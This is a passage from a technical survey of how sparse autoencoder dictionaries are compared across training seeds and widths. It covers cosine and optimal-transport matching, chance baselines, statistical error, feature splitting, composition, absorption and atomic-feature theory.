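A stricter rule, used by Paulo and Belrose, runs one-to-one matching once on decoder directions and once on encoder rows, and accepts a latent only if it has the same partner both times. In the first example, the decoder directions pair $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$. If the encoder rows instead paired $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ would count as shared.

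If the encoder and decoder matchings were independent random pairings of $n$ latents, they would agree on one latent on average for any $n$, or about one latent in a dictionary of 32,768. But many SAEs begin training with each latent's encoder row equal to its decoder direction. Before training, the two matchings of such SAEs agree on every latent, even though the directions are random. Agreement therefore means little without a similarity cutoff as well.

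### Matching by optimal transport

All these rules weight latents equally, regardless of how much each contributes to the reconstruction. Suvorikova and colleagues instead weight each latent by its energy, which is its mean squared activation over a sample of tokens. They divide each energy by its dictionary's total, so the weights $a_j$ of the first dictionary and $b_k$ of the second each sum to 1.

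Optimal transport then finds the cheapest way to turn the first set of weights into the second. A transport plan is a table $P$ in which $P_{jk}$ is the weight moved from latent $j$ to latent $k$. Each row must add up to $a_j$ and each column to $b_k$, so a latent can divide its weight among several partners. Moving one unit of weight costs

$$c_{jk}=2\,(1-\rho_{jk})$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the uncentred activation similarity. The cost is 0 for latents with proportional activations and 2 for latents that never fire together. The transport cost of the whole comparison is $\sum_{j,k}c_{jk}P_{jk}$, so a lower value means closer dictionaries.

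Suppose the four numbers in the first example are activation similarities, and the energy weights are 0.8 and 0.2 in A, and 0.9 and 0.1 in B. The costs per unit and the cheapest plan are:

| Pair | Cost per unit | Weight moved | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ to $b_1$ | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| $a_1$ to $b_2$ | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| $a_2$ to $b_1$ | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| $a_2$ to $b_2$ | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |

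The transport cost is 0.19. With equal weights of 0.5, the optimal plan is the earlier one-to-one matching, and the cost rises to 0.50. The energy-weighted cost is lower because most of the energy is in $a_1$ and $b_1$, which are very similar.

The plan also shows how strongly features correspond. In this example, $a_2$ sends all its weight to $b_1$, but this makes up only 22% of the weight that $b_1$ receives. Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar case in their 64-latent SAEs, where two latents from different seeds both responded mainly to words such as "mom" and "dad". The plan assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, and this made up about 55% of the second latent's weight.

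Energy weighting can make the score depend on very few latents. In SAEs with 3,072 or 6,144 latents for three larger models, 2 to 16 latents held about half of the energy, and they often fired on punctuation and common function words. But these latents accounted for only 16% to 29% of the transport cost, while the weakest latents, which together held about a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%.

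Suvorikova and colleagues also add a penalty of strength $\varepsilon$ that favours spreading weight over many partners. The penalty makes the plan unique and lets them calculate confidence intervals, but an SAE no longer has zero cost when compared with itself. At $\varepsilon = 0.30$, the 64-latent SAEs had costs of about 0.38 against themselves and 0.97 to 1.08 against one another. The spreading can be much worse in larger dictionaries. When they compared each Pythia-160M SAE with itself at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, only 28% to 29% of the weight stayed on the same latent. Transport costs are therefore comparable only at the same $\varepsilon$, and reports should include the self-comparison costs.

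### The 0.7 cutoff and the difference between means and fractions

The cutoff of 0.7 is a convention and doesn't follow from any theory of SAEs. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, at which roughly half of one direction's squared length lies along the other ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). A match above the cutoff need not be unique, because the directions in an SAE's dictionary aren't perpendicular. In the first example, $b_1$ has cosines of 0.90 and 0.95 with two different latents. If the dictionary's directions were perpendicular, a latent's squared cosines with them would add up to at most 1, so no more than one cosine could exceed 0.707.

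The right cutoff depends on what the match is meant to show. In removal experiments on vision models, Li found that 0.7 is too low to establish that two latents have the same effect. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) uses 0.95 to decide whether a known feature in artificial data has been recovered.

Two pairs of dictionaries can have similar mean cosines but very different shared fractions, because the shared fraction depends only on whether each match passes the cutoff. If every match has a cosine of 0.69, the mean is 0.69 and the shared fraction is zero. If 60% of the matches are perfect and the rest have a cosine of 0.2, the mean is 0.68 but the shared fraction is 60%.

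The SAEs that Suvorikova and colleagues compared are close to the first case. Their nearest-neighbour mean was 0.435, but only 1.1% of latents (less than one per dictionary) reached a decoder cosine of 0.7. The same SAEs had a shared fraction of about 30% when measured by activation similarity.

The contrast is even sharper in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, which compares 200 trained SAEs with the 256 true features behind their artificial data, under ten settings. The median best cosine, averaged within each setting, was between 0.47 and 0.73, yet no setting had more than 3.6% of its features matched at a cosine of 0.95. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but they used at least ten times as many active latents as there were true features present. Most learned directions were related to the true ones without matching any of them closely.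 A histogram of the similarities would distinguish this broad spread from a mixture of good and bad matches, but a mean or a single fraction cannot.

### The best match between random directions

Random dictionaries also have best matches, and their similarity can be surprisingly high. Let $c$ be the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions. Its average is zero. Its average square is $1/d$, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and no coordinate is special. For large $d$, the cosine is approximately normally distributed, and the probability that it exceeds $t$ is roughly

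$$P(c>t)\approx e^{-dt^2/2}$$

A latent has $n$ candidates in the other dictionary, so about $n\,e^{-dt^2/2}$ of them exceed $t$. The best candidate is near the value of $t$ at which this number falls to 1. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

For $n = 8{,}192$ and $d = 512$, the approximation gives 0.19, slightly above the average best cosine of about 0.17 from a more exact calculation. Two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, so the best match looks far more similar than a typical pair just because there are thousands of candidates.

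Dictionary size barely affects this chance level, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of $n$. Raising $n$ from 8,192 to 131,072 increases the estimate only from 0.19 to 0.21. The number of dimensions matters more. With 131,072 latents in 4,096 dimensions, the estimate is 0.08.

When there are very few dimensions, chance can account for most of a score. In *Position*, Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on artificial data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions. They measured recovery by applying the same formula to the learned and true directions. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and standard SAEs 0.63, and agreement between seeds tracked recovery during training. They concluded that PW-MCC can replace a comparison with the true directions when those are unknown. But random directions would score roughly 0.6 in this setting, so the standard SAEs had recovered hardly anything. The test also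 gave the SAEs exactly as many latents as there were true directions, and nobody knows the right number for a language model.

Every score needs its own chance level. One-to-one matching gives random dictionaries a lower mean score than nearest-neighbour matching does, because each latent can be matched only once. The absolute value in PW-MCC raises the chance level a little, because it makes strongly negative cosines count as good matches. For uncentred activation similarity, the chance level rises with the firing rate. In the 64-latent SAEs, where 16 latents are active at a time, it would be 0.25 for two average latents that fire at constant strength. We therefore can't tell from a mean activation similarity of 0.57 and a mean decoder cosine of 0.41 whether the SAEs agree more on activations than on directions.

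The easiest way to find the chance level is to run the same matching rule on two random dictionaries of the same size. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) does this for SAEs trained on neural networks that solve physics equations. It compares the mean one-to-one cosine between SAEs trained with different seeds with the value for two random Gaussian dictionaries.

### Uneven activations

The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, but a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. An SAE learns directions that help reconstruct these activations, so its latents tend to point towards the directions where they vary most. Two SAEs can therefore resemble each other more than random dictionaries do, even if they share no latents.

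Suppose we draw random directions with the same unevenness as the activations, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal axis. The average squared cosine between two such directions is then roughly $1/d_{\text{eff}}$ instead of $1/d$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

This effective dimension equals $d$ if all the variances are equal and is lower otherwise. If activations in 512 dimensions have an effective dimension of 100, the estimated chance level for 8,192 latents rises from 0.19 to 0.42. A component that all the latents share raises the chance level further. If every latent's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with one common direction and is otherwise random, the average cosine between two latents is 0.25 before any search for the best match.

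A baseline should therefore preserve as much of this structure as possible. Patil and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested whether latents follow physical quantities such as the steepness of a wave. Randomly shuffling a quantity across space and time destroys its smoothness, so every smooth quantity passed the test easily. They instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as baselines, because these also produce smooth activations. To compare dictionaries, we could draw the random directions from a distribution with the same variances as the activations.

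### Good reconstruction before agreement

A dictionary can become good at reconstructing activations long before its features match those of a dictionary trained from another seed. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* measured reconstruction and the MMCS between seeds during training, and compared the MMCS with the level for random dictionaries. Liu calculated that level from the exact distribution of the largest cosine among random unit vectors, and the result was within 0.03% of simulated values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

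The first test used a small transformer that performs arithmetic modulo 113 and has 128-dimensional activations. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when the decoders still agreed no better than random dictionaries. For TopK SAEs, MMCS kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. This is 2.44 times chance, so the chance level is about 0.30. Liu found the same delay in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

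Stopping training too early can also make dictionary size look more important than it is. In one layer of Pythia-410M, dictionaries had seemed to agree only if they weren't too wide relative to the effective dimension of the activations. Liu varied the ratio of width to effective dimension from 1.3 to 10, and with enough training, SAEs at every ratio reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level. However, Liu's chance level treats all directions as equally likely, so activations that are spread unevenly across directions may account for part of these multiples.

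Agreement can also be misleadingly high early in training. Some training procedures replace dead latents with new ones. In Liu's test, this raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the score later fell below that of SAEs trained without replacement. The early agreement may have been high because the procedure pointed the new latents towards the same poorly reconstructed inputs in every run.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar delay in SAEs trained with limited compute on a stored set of activations. Reconstruction seemed to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the chance level. Longer training increased agreement between decoders, but agreement between activations and between effects on the model lagged behind.

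One reason for the delay is that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs with some weights kept at or near their random starting values. One version freezes its decoder directions and trains the rest. Two such SAEs from different seeds would agree only at chance level. Yet the partly frozen SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72). Good results on the usual quality tests are therefore no evidence that another seed would learn the same latents.

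### Dependence between pairs of seeds

Agreement scores usually average over all pairs of trained SAEs, and these pairs aren't independent. Five SAEs give ten pairs, but each SAE is in four of them, so one bad training run would lower four of the ten scores.

Suppose each SAE shifts all its scores by its own random amount, with variance $\sigma^2$, and nothing else varies. Each pair then has variance $2\sigma^2$, and treating the ten pairs as independent gives a variance of $0.2\sigma^2$ for their mean. The true variance is $0.8\sigma^2$, because the mean depends on only five random amounts and each one affects four pairs. The naive standard error is therefore half the true one. With nine SAEs and 36 pairs, the true standard error is 2.8 times the naive one.

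A jackknife avoids this error by leaving out one SAE at a time, with all its pairs, and measuring how much the average changes. Suvorikova and colleagues used it to compare two topics. With five seeds, the standard error due to seeds was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 due to the choice of documents. More documents would have done little to reduce the total uncertainty, but using 20 seeds reduced the seed error to 0.0013.

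### Errors from the choice of documents

Scores based on decoder directions don't depend on which documents are sampled, but activation similarity and transport costs do. Tokens from the same document tend to resemble one another, so a thousand tokens from one story carry less information than a thousand from different stories. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore estimate the error by resampling whole documents. They use the same resampled documents for every pair of SAEs to preserve the dependence between pairs.

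Even this method fails if rare documents have a large influence. In a simulation, one document in 200 was of a rare type that strongly affected the transport plan. Confidence regions that should have contained the true plan 95% of the time did so only 27.5% of the time with 64 documents and 85% with 1,024. Coverage was so low with 64 documents because 145 of the 200 samples of that size contained no document of the rare type, so resampling those samples could not reveal its effect. Many SAE latents fire only on unusual subjects, so a small evaluation set can easily miss the documents that matter for them.

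### Agreement depends on the topic

Suvorikova and colleagues measured the effect of topic on fixed dictionaries by comparing their five 64-latent SAEs on 768 excerpts from children's stories about animals and 768 about family.

| Score, averaged over ten pairs of SAEs | Animals | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation similarity, one-to-one | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Mean activation similarity, nearest neighbour | 0.626 | 0.625 |
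| Shared fraction by activation similarity, cutoff 0.7 | 0.309 | 0.287 |
| Transport cost at $\varepsilon = 0.30$ | 1.028 | 1.054 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in transport cost is 0.023 to 0.030. The difference has the same sign for all ten pairs of SAEs, and for all 190 pairs in the run with 20 seeds. The one-to-one mean is nearly identical for the two topics. The shared fraction drops by 7% because some matches fall below the cutoff, which barely affects the mean.

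About 64% of the difference in transport cost comes from changes in the energy weights, because latents that match poorly have more weight in family stories. The other 36% comes from changes in how similarly the latents fire. The topic words explain only part of the difference, since 78% of it remained after excluding the 3.4% of positions with a listed animal or family word.

The direction of the effect doesn't hold in other models. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger model trained on children's stories, the family cost was between 2.3% lower and 2.1% higher than the animal cost. With ten seeds and 3,072 latents, the confidence intervals for all three models included zero. The total can still be small when its components change in opposite directions. In GPT-2 with 3,072 latents, latents fired less similarly on family stories, which raised the cost by 0.0027, but changes in the energy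 weights lowered it by 0.0029.

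## Dictionary size, splitting and absorption

Two dictionaries of different widths cannot match completely if each latent may have only one partner. Matching a dictionary of 16,384 latents one-to-one with a dictionary of 65,536 leaves at least 49,152 latents of the larger one, or 75%, without a partner. If 14,746 pairs pass the cutoff, they cover 90% of the smaller dictionary but only 22.5% of the larger one. A claim that two dictionaries "share 90%" is therefore ambiguous unless it states which dictionary is the denominator.

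Nearest-neighbour matching has no such ceiling, so its direction matters even more. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, and found that 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one. The other 879 did, but the smaller SAE has only 768 latents, so many of them must have shared a counterpart. The extra latents of a larger dictionary may capture information that the smaller one misses, or divide the same information more finely.

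### Moving latents between SAEs

To distinguish these cases, Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. Suppose the activation vector is (2, 1) and the small SAE reconstructs it as (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a latent that contributes (0, 1) removes the error, so this latent carries information that the small SAE lacked. Adding a latent that contributes (2, 0) changes the reconstruction to (4, 0) and raises the error to 5, because the stitched SAE now represents the same information twice. Leask and colleagues call the first kind of latent a novel latent and the second a reconstruction latent.

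Leask and colleagues ran the experiment on eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they looked for a shortcut using decoder cosine. Latents whose best cosine with the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and those above 0.7 tended to raise it. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the cutoff was nearer to 0.4. They chose both cutoffs by exploring the data. A latent with a best cosine of 0.5 would be novel in GPT-2 but a reconstruction latent in Gemma 2, so the numbers of novel latents in the two models aren't comparable.

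A reconstruction latent has to replace latents in the smaller SAE rather than be added to them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose cosine similarity exceeded the cutoff, then swapped each connected group as a unit. This let them move step by step from the SAE with 768 latents to the one with 12,288. Adding novel latents raised L0 and lowered the error. Swapping groups lowered L0, because the larger SAE represented similar information with fewer active latents. The effect of the swaps on the error is less clear, since the paper reports an average improvement in one place and a general worsening in another.

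The novel latents show that small SAEs miss some information altogether. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the SAE with 768 latents have decoder cosines of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher where this latent fires than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher. The other novel latents showed a similar pattern on average, and adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

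Some latents would count as novel even without a change in width. Between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 6% of latents had no match in the other SAE with a decoder cosine above 0.7. Between SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 43% of the larger SAE's latents had no such match, so most of the novelty there comes from the added width.

Latents also fire less often as the width grows. The widest GPT-2 SAE has 128 times as many latents as the narrowest, but L0 rises only from 35 to 44. The average latent therefore fires on 4.6% of tokens in the narrowest SAE and 0.04% in the widest.

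### Splitting and composition

Latents can become rarer through feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to replace a general latent with several specific ones. Suppose a model represents an algebra text as the sum of a direction for mathematics and a perpendicular direction for algebra. An SAE could learn one latent for each direction, but both would fire on every algebra text. It could instead learn a single algebra latent that points halfway between the two directions, and similar latents for geometry and other branches. Each text then needs only one active latent, but the dictionary has no latent for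 mathematics in general.

Composition reduces the number of active latents by merging properties that may be unrelated. Leask and colleagues use an example in which each input is a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. A small SAE can represent all nine combinations with six latents, two of which fire on each input. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one fires on each input. If colour and shape have strength 1 along perpendicular directions, the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The larger SAE therefore has a lower loss, even if the model itself never represents "blue square" as a unit.

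The "blue square" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". At a cutoff of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching would find a match for every latent in each dictionary, although no latent appears in both. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel at the same cutoff. Some of the 657 novel latents in GPT-2 may be combinations of this kind, even though the group as a whole reduced the error.

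A combined latent can still be a sensible choice. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, judge SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the activations. In their example of two properties, A and B, that are each either present or absent, a separate latent for "A and B" always lowers L0 by the probability that both occur, but it doesn't always reduce description length. If A and B each occur in 10% of inputs and are independent, their formula gives 0.94 bits per input without the combined latent and 0.95 with it. If they instead occur together in 8% of inputs, the combined latent reduces the description length from 0.94 to 0.69 bits. By this standard, a separate latent for "blue square" is worth adding only if blue things are square unusually often.

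### Taking latents apart with a meta-SAE

If the latents in a large dictionary are compositions, a second SAE should be able to decompose them. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, which is trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE and learned 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction.

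The meta-SAE decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It decomposed a latent for rugby into several meta-latents, including ones for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. To test the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the active meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly in 73% of 1,000 cases, where guessing would give 20%. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough match in topic may often have been enough to pick the right one.

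The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's accuracy fell only slightly. This result supports their view that latents in large SAEs combine latents from smaller ones.

But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous scientists. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from the parts the meta-SAE finds. Related directions tend to share components, and a sparse dictionary can find those components whether or not the model uses them separately.

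### Absorption

Unlike splitting, absorption keeps the general latent, but that latent doesn't fire on some inputs where it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word, where the correct answer is always known. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead.

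Chanin and colleagues found the direction for "starts with S" by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent is on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. The "short" latent had taken over the main latent's role for this word. Removing it affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other latent did. After they removed its component along the S direction, removing the rest of it had no significant effect.

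Sparsity explains this too. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so an SAE can add the S direction to the latent for "short" and switch off the general latent there. Let $g$ be the general direction and $s$ a perpendicular specific one, both present with strength 1, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The general latent then has an activation of $1-\delta$, the specific latent has an activation of 1, and the specific latent's decoder column is $s+\delta g$. The reconstruction is

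$$(1-\delta)\,g+(s+\delta g)=g+s$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty on such inputs is $2-\delta$, so it is lowest at full absorption. In this proof, the specific latent's decoder column grows to a length of 1.41. If every column must have length one, the latent's activation grows instead and the penalty at full absorption is 1.41. That is still less than 2, so the incentive remains.

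Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general feature in artificial data, the general latent still fired alongside the specific one, but with an activation of about 0.2 instead of 1. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the general latent stopped firing. An analyst who counts only activations above 0.5 would therefore see complete absorption, but would see hardly any with a cutoff of zero.

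To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the latents for that letter fires. They count a word as absorbed if removing one other latent affects the model's spelling much more than removing any other, and if that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

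This rate was higher in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with about 16,000, and it rose as L0 fell. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for other models. Splitting also became more common at low L0. First-letter latents missed fewer words in SAEs with a high L0 than in very sparse ones, but they made more false detections.

The measured rates are probably too low, because the method ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the information about the first letter to a later token, so removing a latent at the word itself has little effect.

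### Hedging and a badly chosen L0

Splitting, composition and absorption all make activations sparser. Hedging instead reduces the reconstruction error of a dictionary that is too narrow. A dictionary with no latent for a feature can still capture part of it by tilting the latent of a correlated feature towards it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists hedging alongside splitting and absorption among the documented failures of SAEs.

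Suppose a dictionary has only one latent for a group of inputs. Every input in the group contains a general feature, and half also contain a specific feature perpendicular to it, both with strength 1. If the latent points along the general feature, the average squared error is 0.5. Tilting it 32 degrees towards the specific feature reduces the error to 0.19, the lowest a single direction can reach. But the tilted latent adds some of the specific feature to inputs that don't contain it. A wider dictionary could avoid this by giving the specific feature its own latent.

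An unsuitable L0 can also cause an SAE to mix features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) cites Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a badly chosen L0 causes SAEs to learn incorrect features with correlated directions. If an input contains more features than the SAE may activate, the SAE has to combine some of them, however wide its dictionary is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking how close the learned directions are to perpendicular when choosing L0.

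### What the similarity measures report

Suvorikova and colleagues derived the activation similarities for idealised cases of splitting and absorption. Suppose a parent latent with energy $m$ splits into children that fire on separate inputs at the parent's original strength. A child with energy $m_i$ has an activation similarity with the parent of

$$\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}}=\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

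With four equal children, this is $\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$, although the decoder cosine is still 1 if the children keep the parent's direction. A general latent that loses a share $\varphi$ of its energy to absorption has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$ with the complete version, or 0.84 for a loss of 30%.

The table compares these cases with the colour and hedging examples. All features are perpendicular and have the same strength whenever they are present.

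| Latents compared | Decoder cosine | Activation similarity | Jaccard overlap of firing patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and one of four equal children | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| "Blue" and "blue square" | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| General latent before and after losing 30% | 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Specific latent before and after absorbing the general direction | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| General latent before and after hedging | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1 |

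At a cutoff of 0.7, all of these pairs would count as shared under decoder cosine, but the splitting and composition pairs would not under activation similarity.

One-to-one matching pairs a split parent with one of its four children and leaves the other three unmatched, whereas a transport plan sends 25% of the parent's weight to each child. In the absorption case, the general latent sends 70% of its weight to its reduced version and 30% to the absorbing latent, while the specific latent sends all of its weight to the absorbing latent. These shares match how the energy moved, but they are exact only if no other latents compete for the weight and, for absorption, if the penalty that spreads weight over many partners is close to zero.

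The total transport cost is less informative. Each child in the four-way split has an activation similarity of 0.5 with the parent, so the transport cost is 1 per unit of weight, half of the maximum, even though the two dictionaries reconstruct exactly the same vectors. Summing the children's activations would restore the parent's activation and raise the similarity to 1. Researchers therefore need to compare groups of latents as well as pairs to recognise a split.

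### Why the training objective favours splitting and absorption

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, showed that splitting and absorption follow from the L1 training objective itself. The analysis assumes an ideal encoder that can choose the best activations for each input. It gives a condition that any two latents in an optimal dictionary must satisfy. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their activations, $\bar z_2$ the mean of $z_2$ over all inputs, and $\theta$ the angle between their directions. If the second latent is sometimes inactive, then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the lowest and highest values of

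$$\frac{z_2-\bar z_2}{\bar z_2}$$

on inputs where $z_1=0$.

Suppose the first latent is for dogs and the second for labradors. Whenever the dog latent is inactive, the labrador latent is inactive too, so the fraction is always −1. The condition then requires a cosine of 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. A dictionary that represents dogs and labradors along different directions is therefore never optimal if the labrador latent fires only when the dog latent does.

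Latents for labradors and poodles, by contrast, satisfy the condition easily. The labrador latent sometimes fires when the poodle latent is inactive, and if it fires on at most half of all inputs, the range extends from −1 to at least 1, which allows any angle. Splitting replaces the dog latent with one latent per breed. Absorption keeps a dog latent but limits it to dogs that no other latent covers, so it becomes another exclusive category.

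Dorrell found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 SAE when the text resembled the SAE's training data. Violations appeared on code and on French and German Wikipedia. They also appeared when Dorrell applied the SAE to other layers, and they increased with distance from the layer it was trained on.

The theory also predicts that splitting has no natural end. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions have activations of 3 and 4 on some input. A single latent that points at the input needs an activation of only 5, so it reduces the L1 penalty from 7 to 5. With unlimited width, one optimal solution gives every input its own latent. Inputs can share a latent only if they lie in the same direction from the SAE's bias vector. Real SAEs are much narrower and have simpler encoders, but the result shows that splitting can reflect the objective instead of the model.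 The lack of a latent for dogs in a dictionary is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a general representation of dogs.

### Latents that persist across widths

Peng and colleagues assume that a fixed list of atomic features exists and that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ of them. They proved that if these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every vector exactly must be less sparse, using at least $2K$ latents on some input.

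Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full list, so Peng and colleagues also proved what they call the recovery principle. Rank the atomic features by how often they occur, and let $p_i$ be the frequency of feature $i$. An SAE with $m$ latents and a suitable sparsity recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

where the sum covers all features ranked below $m$ and $C$ is a constant. Widening the SAE shrinks the sum, so new features meet the condition and those that already met it still do. If the theory is right, many latents in a small SAE should therefore reappear in every larger one.

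Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and matched the SAE with 4,096 latents one to one with each of the five larger ones. A latent counts as persistent if it has a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in all five comparisons.

| Embedding model | Persistent by decoder cosine | Persistent by activation correlation |
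|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-2 | 72.6% | 59.7% |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 69.4% | 66.4% |

Frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. The 72.6% in the first row corresponds to about 2,970 latents, which is only 2.3% of the largest dictionary. So even when most of a small dictionary's latents persist in a large one, almost all of the large dictionary's latents can be absent from the small one.

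The theory also implies that a general latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues found examples of this. The table shows how often the best latent for the prefix "a" in SAEs for the Gemini model fired on inputs with three more specific prefixes.

| SAE width | Prefix "ab" | Prefix "ap" | Prefix "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
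| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had largely replaced the general latent. At 131,072, the general latent fired on nearly all the inputs again, and the specific latents remained. Peng and colleagues explain this in terms of "molecules", which are directions that mix several atomic features. The "ab" latent in the middle row combines the directions for "ab" and "a", with weights of 0.85 and 0.36. In the largest SAE, the two directions have separate latents. The weight of 0.36 on "a" also shows that a child's direction can be far from its parent's, so a cutoff of 0.7 on decoder cosine would miss this split.

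These SAEs differed in the number of active latents as well as in width, with 32 in the smaller SAEs and 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues used 128 active latents at every width, the dip in the middle disappeared, but the persistence results held. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

### Whether any width is the right one

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning they cannot be divided further. They conclude that larger SAEs are unlikely to provide such a set, because small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain features composed of simpler ones. Peng and colleagues argue that atomic features exist and that dictionaries mix them only when they are too small or too sparse.

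The experiments conflict less than these conclusions do. The GPT-2 SAEs had about 40 active latents per token at every width, and Leask and colleagues did not test whether a higher L0 would have removed the compositions. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption fell as L0 rose, which suggests that a higher L0 might help. But they also found that dense SAEs had less precise latents, so raising L0 alone is not a solution. The data also differ. Leask and colleagues used the residual stream, while Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts and name the residual stream as a next step for testing their theory.

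The difference in training objectives may also explain why general latents return despite Dorrell's result that they are never optimal. A general latent that fires together with a specific one adds to the L1 penalty, but a TopK SAE has no such penalty and can activate both if $k$ is large enough. Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in TopK SAEs, so TopK selection alone doesn't prevent it.

The evidence for atomic features is still indirect. The recovery principle guarantees very little at realistic widths. If feature frequency falls with the square of rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the width, so going from 4,096 to 131,072 latents raises it less than sixfold. The observed persistence far exceeds this guarantee and is consistent with the theory, but much lower persistence would have been consistent too. Peng and colleagues also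 treat the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms when they decompose the latents of smaller SAEs. This shows that the larger SAE separates what the smaller one mixes, but an even larger SAE might split its latents again.

Uneven activations alone can make dictionaries look alike, so Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text and compared them with a principal component analysis baseline. Principal component analysis finds the axes along which data vary most. Pairs of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while the baseline had a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%. Something beyond the overall shape of the data must therefore lead SAEs to similar directions.

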